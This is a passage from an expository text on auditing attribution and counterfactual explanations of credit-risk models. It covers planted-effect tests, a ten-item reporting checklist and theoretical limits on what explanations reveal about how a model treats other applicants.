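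The loan auditor could train a copy of the model on altered records in which age strongly affects the outcome, confirm the effect by changing applicants' ages, and run the 12 specifications on the copy. If the specifications with a row of zeros don't detect the effect of age in the copy, their negative result for the real model is weak evidence that age has no effect. If they do detect it, the negative result is more credible, although a real effect may be weaker or more complicated than the planted one.

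The auditor chose the narrower claim about approved applicants after seeing the table, so it needs its own test. If every entry in the table were an independent coin toss, at least one of the three rows would be all "yes" about 18% of the time. The auditor should therefore set aside some refused applicants before the audit begins and later run the four specifications on them. This catches findings that depend on the particular applicants in the first sample, but not faults in the method, which will probably recur with new applicants.

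Changing the input directly can reveal such a fault. The auditor replaces each refused applicant's age with that of an approved applicant, keeps everything else the same, and records how much the score changes and how many refusals become approvals. This test needs no attribution method. Some of the altered records will be unrealistic, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of credit history, so the auditor should also report the result without them.

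### What to report

The report should list every specification with its result. Linde, Sun and colleagues reran a study of how much news outlets in different countries write about China, using 144 combinations of choices. Every estimate had the same sign as the original one, but some of the 95% intervals included zero. Readers of the full results can see that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The team also wants researchers to report combinations for which the software failed, which published papers usually leave out.

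Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for each specification based on attributions. The right-hand column shows how they fill it in for a credit risk model.

| Item | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model, its training data, the output explained, and whether the explanation covers one case or many | Boosted decision trees; one applicant's probability of default |
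| 2. Features and display | What counts as a feature, any grouping, and whether scores are signed, absolute, clipped or averaged | The 14 columns of the dataset |
| 3. Baseline or background data | Which reference inputs, and how many | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. Meaning of absence | How the method fills in absent features | Independently of the features present |
| 5. Path or sampling plan | The route from baseline to input, or how the method samples sets of features | An exact algorithm for trees |
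| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Which rules the method satisfies and which it doesn't | Attributions add up to the difference in output, among others |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Number of samples or steps, seeds and remaining error | None, since the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether attributions change when someone randomizes the model or its training labels | Cosine similarity below 0.1 with a randomized model |
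| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Problems likely in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so their joint effect may be understated |

Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when someone adds small random changes to the input.

The example does not fully meet the checklist. It omits the display rule (item 2) and a measure of stability (item 9). The calculation in item 7 is exact only for the 1,000 chosen records, and another 1,000 could give somewhat different scores. A reader could spot these gaps quickly with the checklist, which is a reason to use it.

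None of the checklist's ten items covers how many specifications the researchers tried, so an auditor could complete every item for just the one specification that gave the expected answer. Auditors should therefore include the full table of results with the checklist. Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal and not yet an agreed standard.

### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Even from a complete report, readers may not learn how the model treats anyone other than the applicant whose decision is explained. Günther and colleagues proved that exact SHAP values are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth. This is because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give any finite set of other applicants any outputs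 without changing these quantities.

The proof assumes that features vary continuously, which would mean two applicants almost never have exactly the same value. Real applicants often share a region or an occupation, so the result may not fully apply to loan data.

Other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. We can't infer anything about other inputs from a model's sensitivity at one input if the sensitivity can change arbitrarily fast between inputs. It is informative if we know limits on both the sensitivity and how fast it changes. A rule such as "the model approves applicants who earn over $50,000 and have no missed payments" is informative if it has no exceptions. If it holds for only 95% of such applicants, a complex enough model can give any finite sample of them any mix of decisions.

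A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse the model's decision. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant earning $40,000 that the model would have approved the same application at $45,000. If this is just one approved case that the software found, the model might still refuse the applicant at $46,000. If it is the smallest change of any kind that reverses the decision, the applicant also learns that no smaller change would have worked. Smallest-change counterfactuals are informative even for complex models, but practical software searches by rules of thumb and can't guarantee that it has found the smallest change.

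Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explained cases, because a complex model can match each explanation by changing its behavior in a tiny region. But these results cover only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Many explanations together might still show that some behavior is unlikely, as a random sample of new applicants can, but the paper leaves that question open.

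They also treat informativeness as a minimum requirement. An explanation can pass without being useful, because it may restrict the model's behavior only in a very small region. They suggest publishing information about the model's complexity with the explanation. For a decision tree, the lender can state the maximum depth. For a neural network, the lender would need to establish how fast its sensitivity can change. If the lender can't do this, an auditor who wants to know how the model treats other applicants should run the model on those applicants' records.
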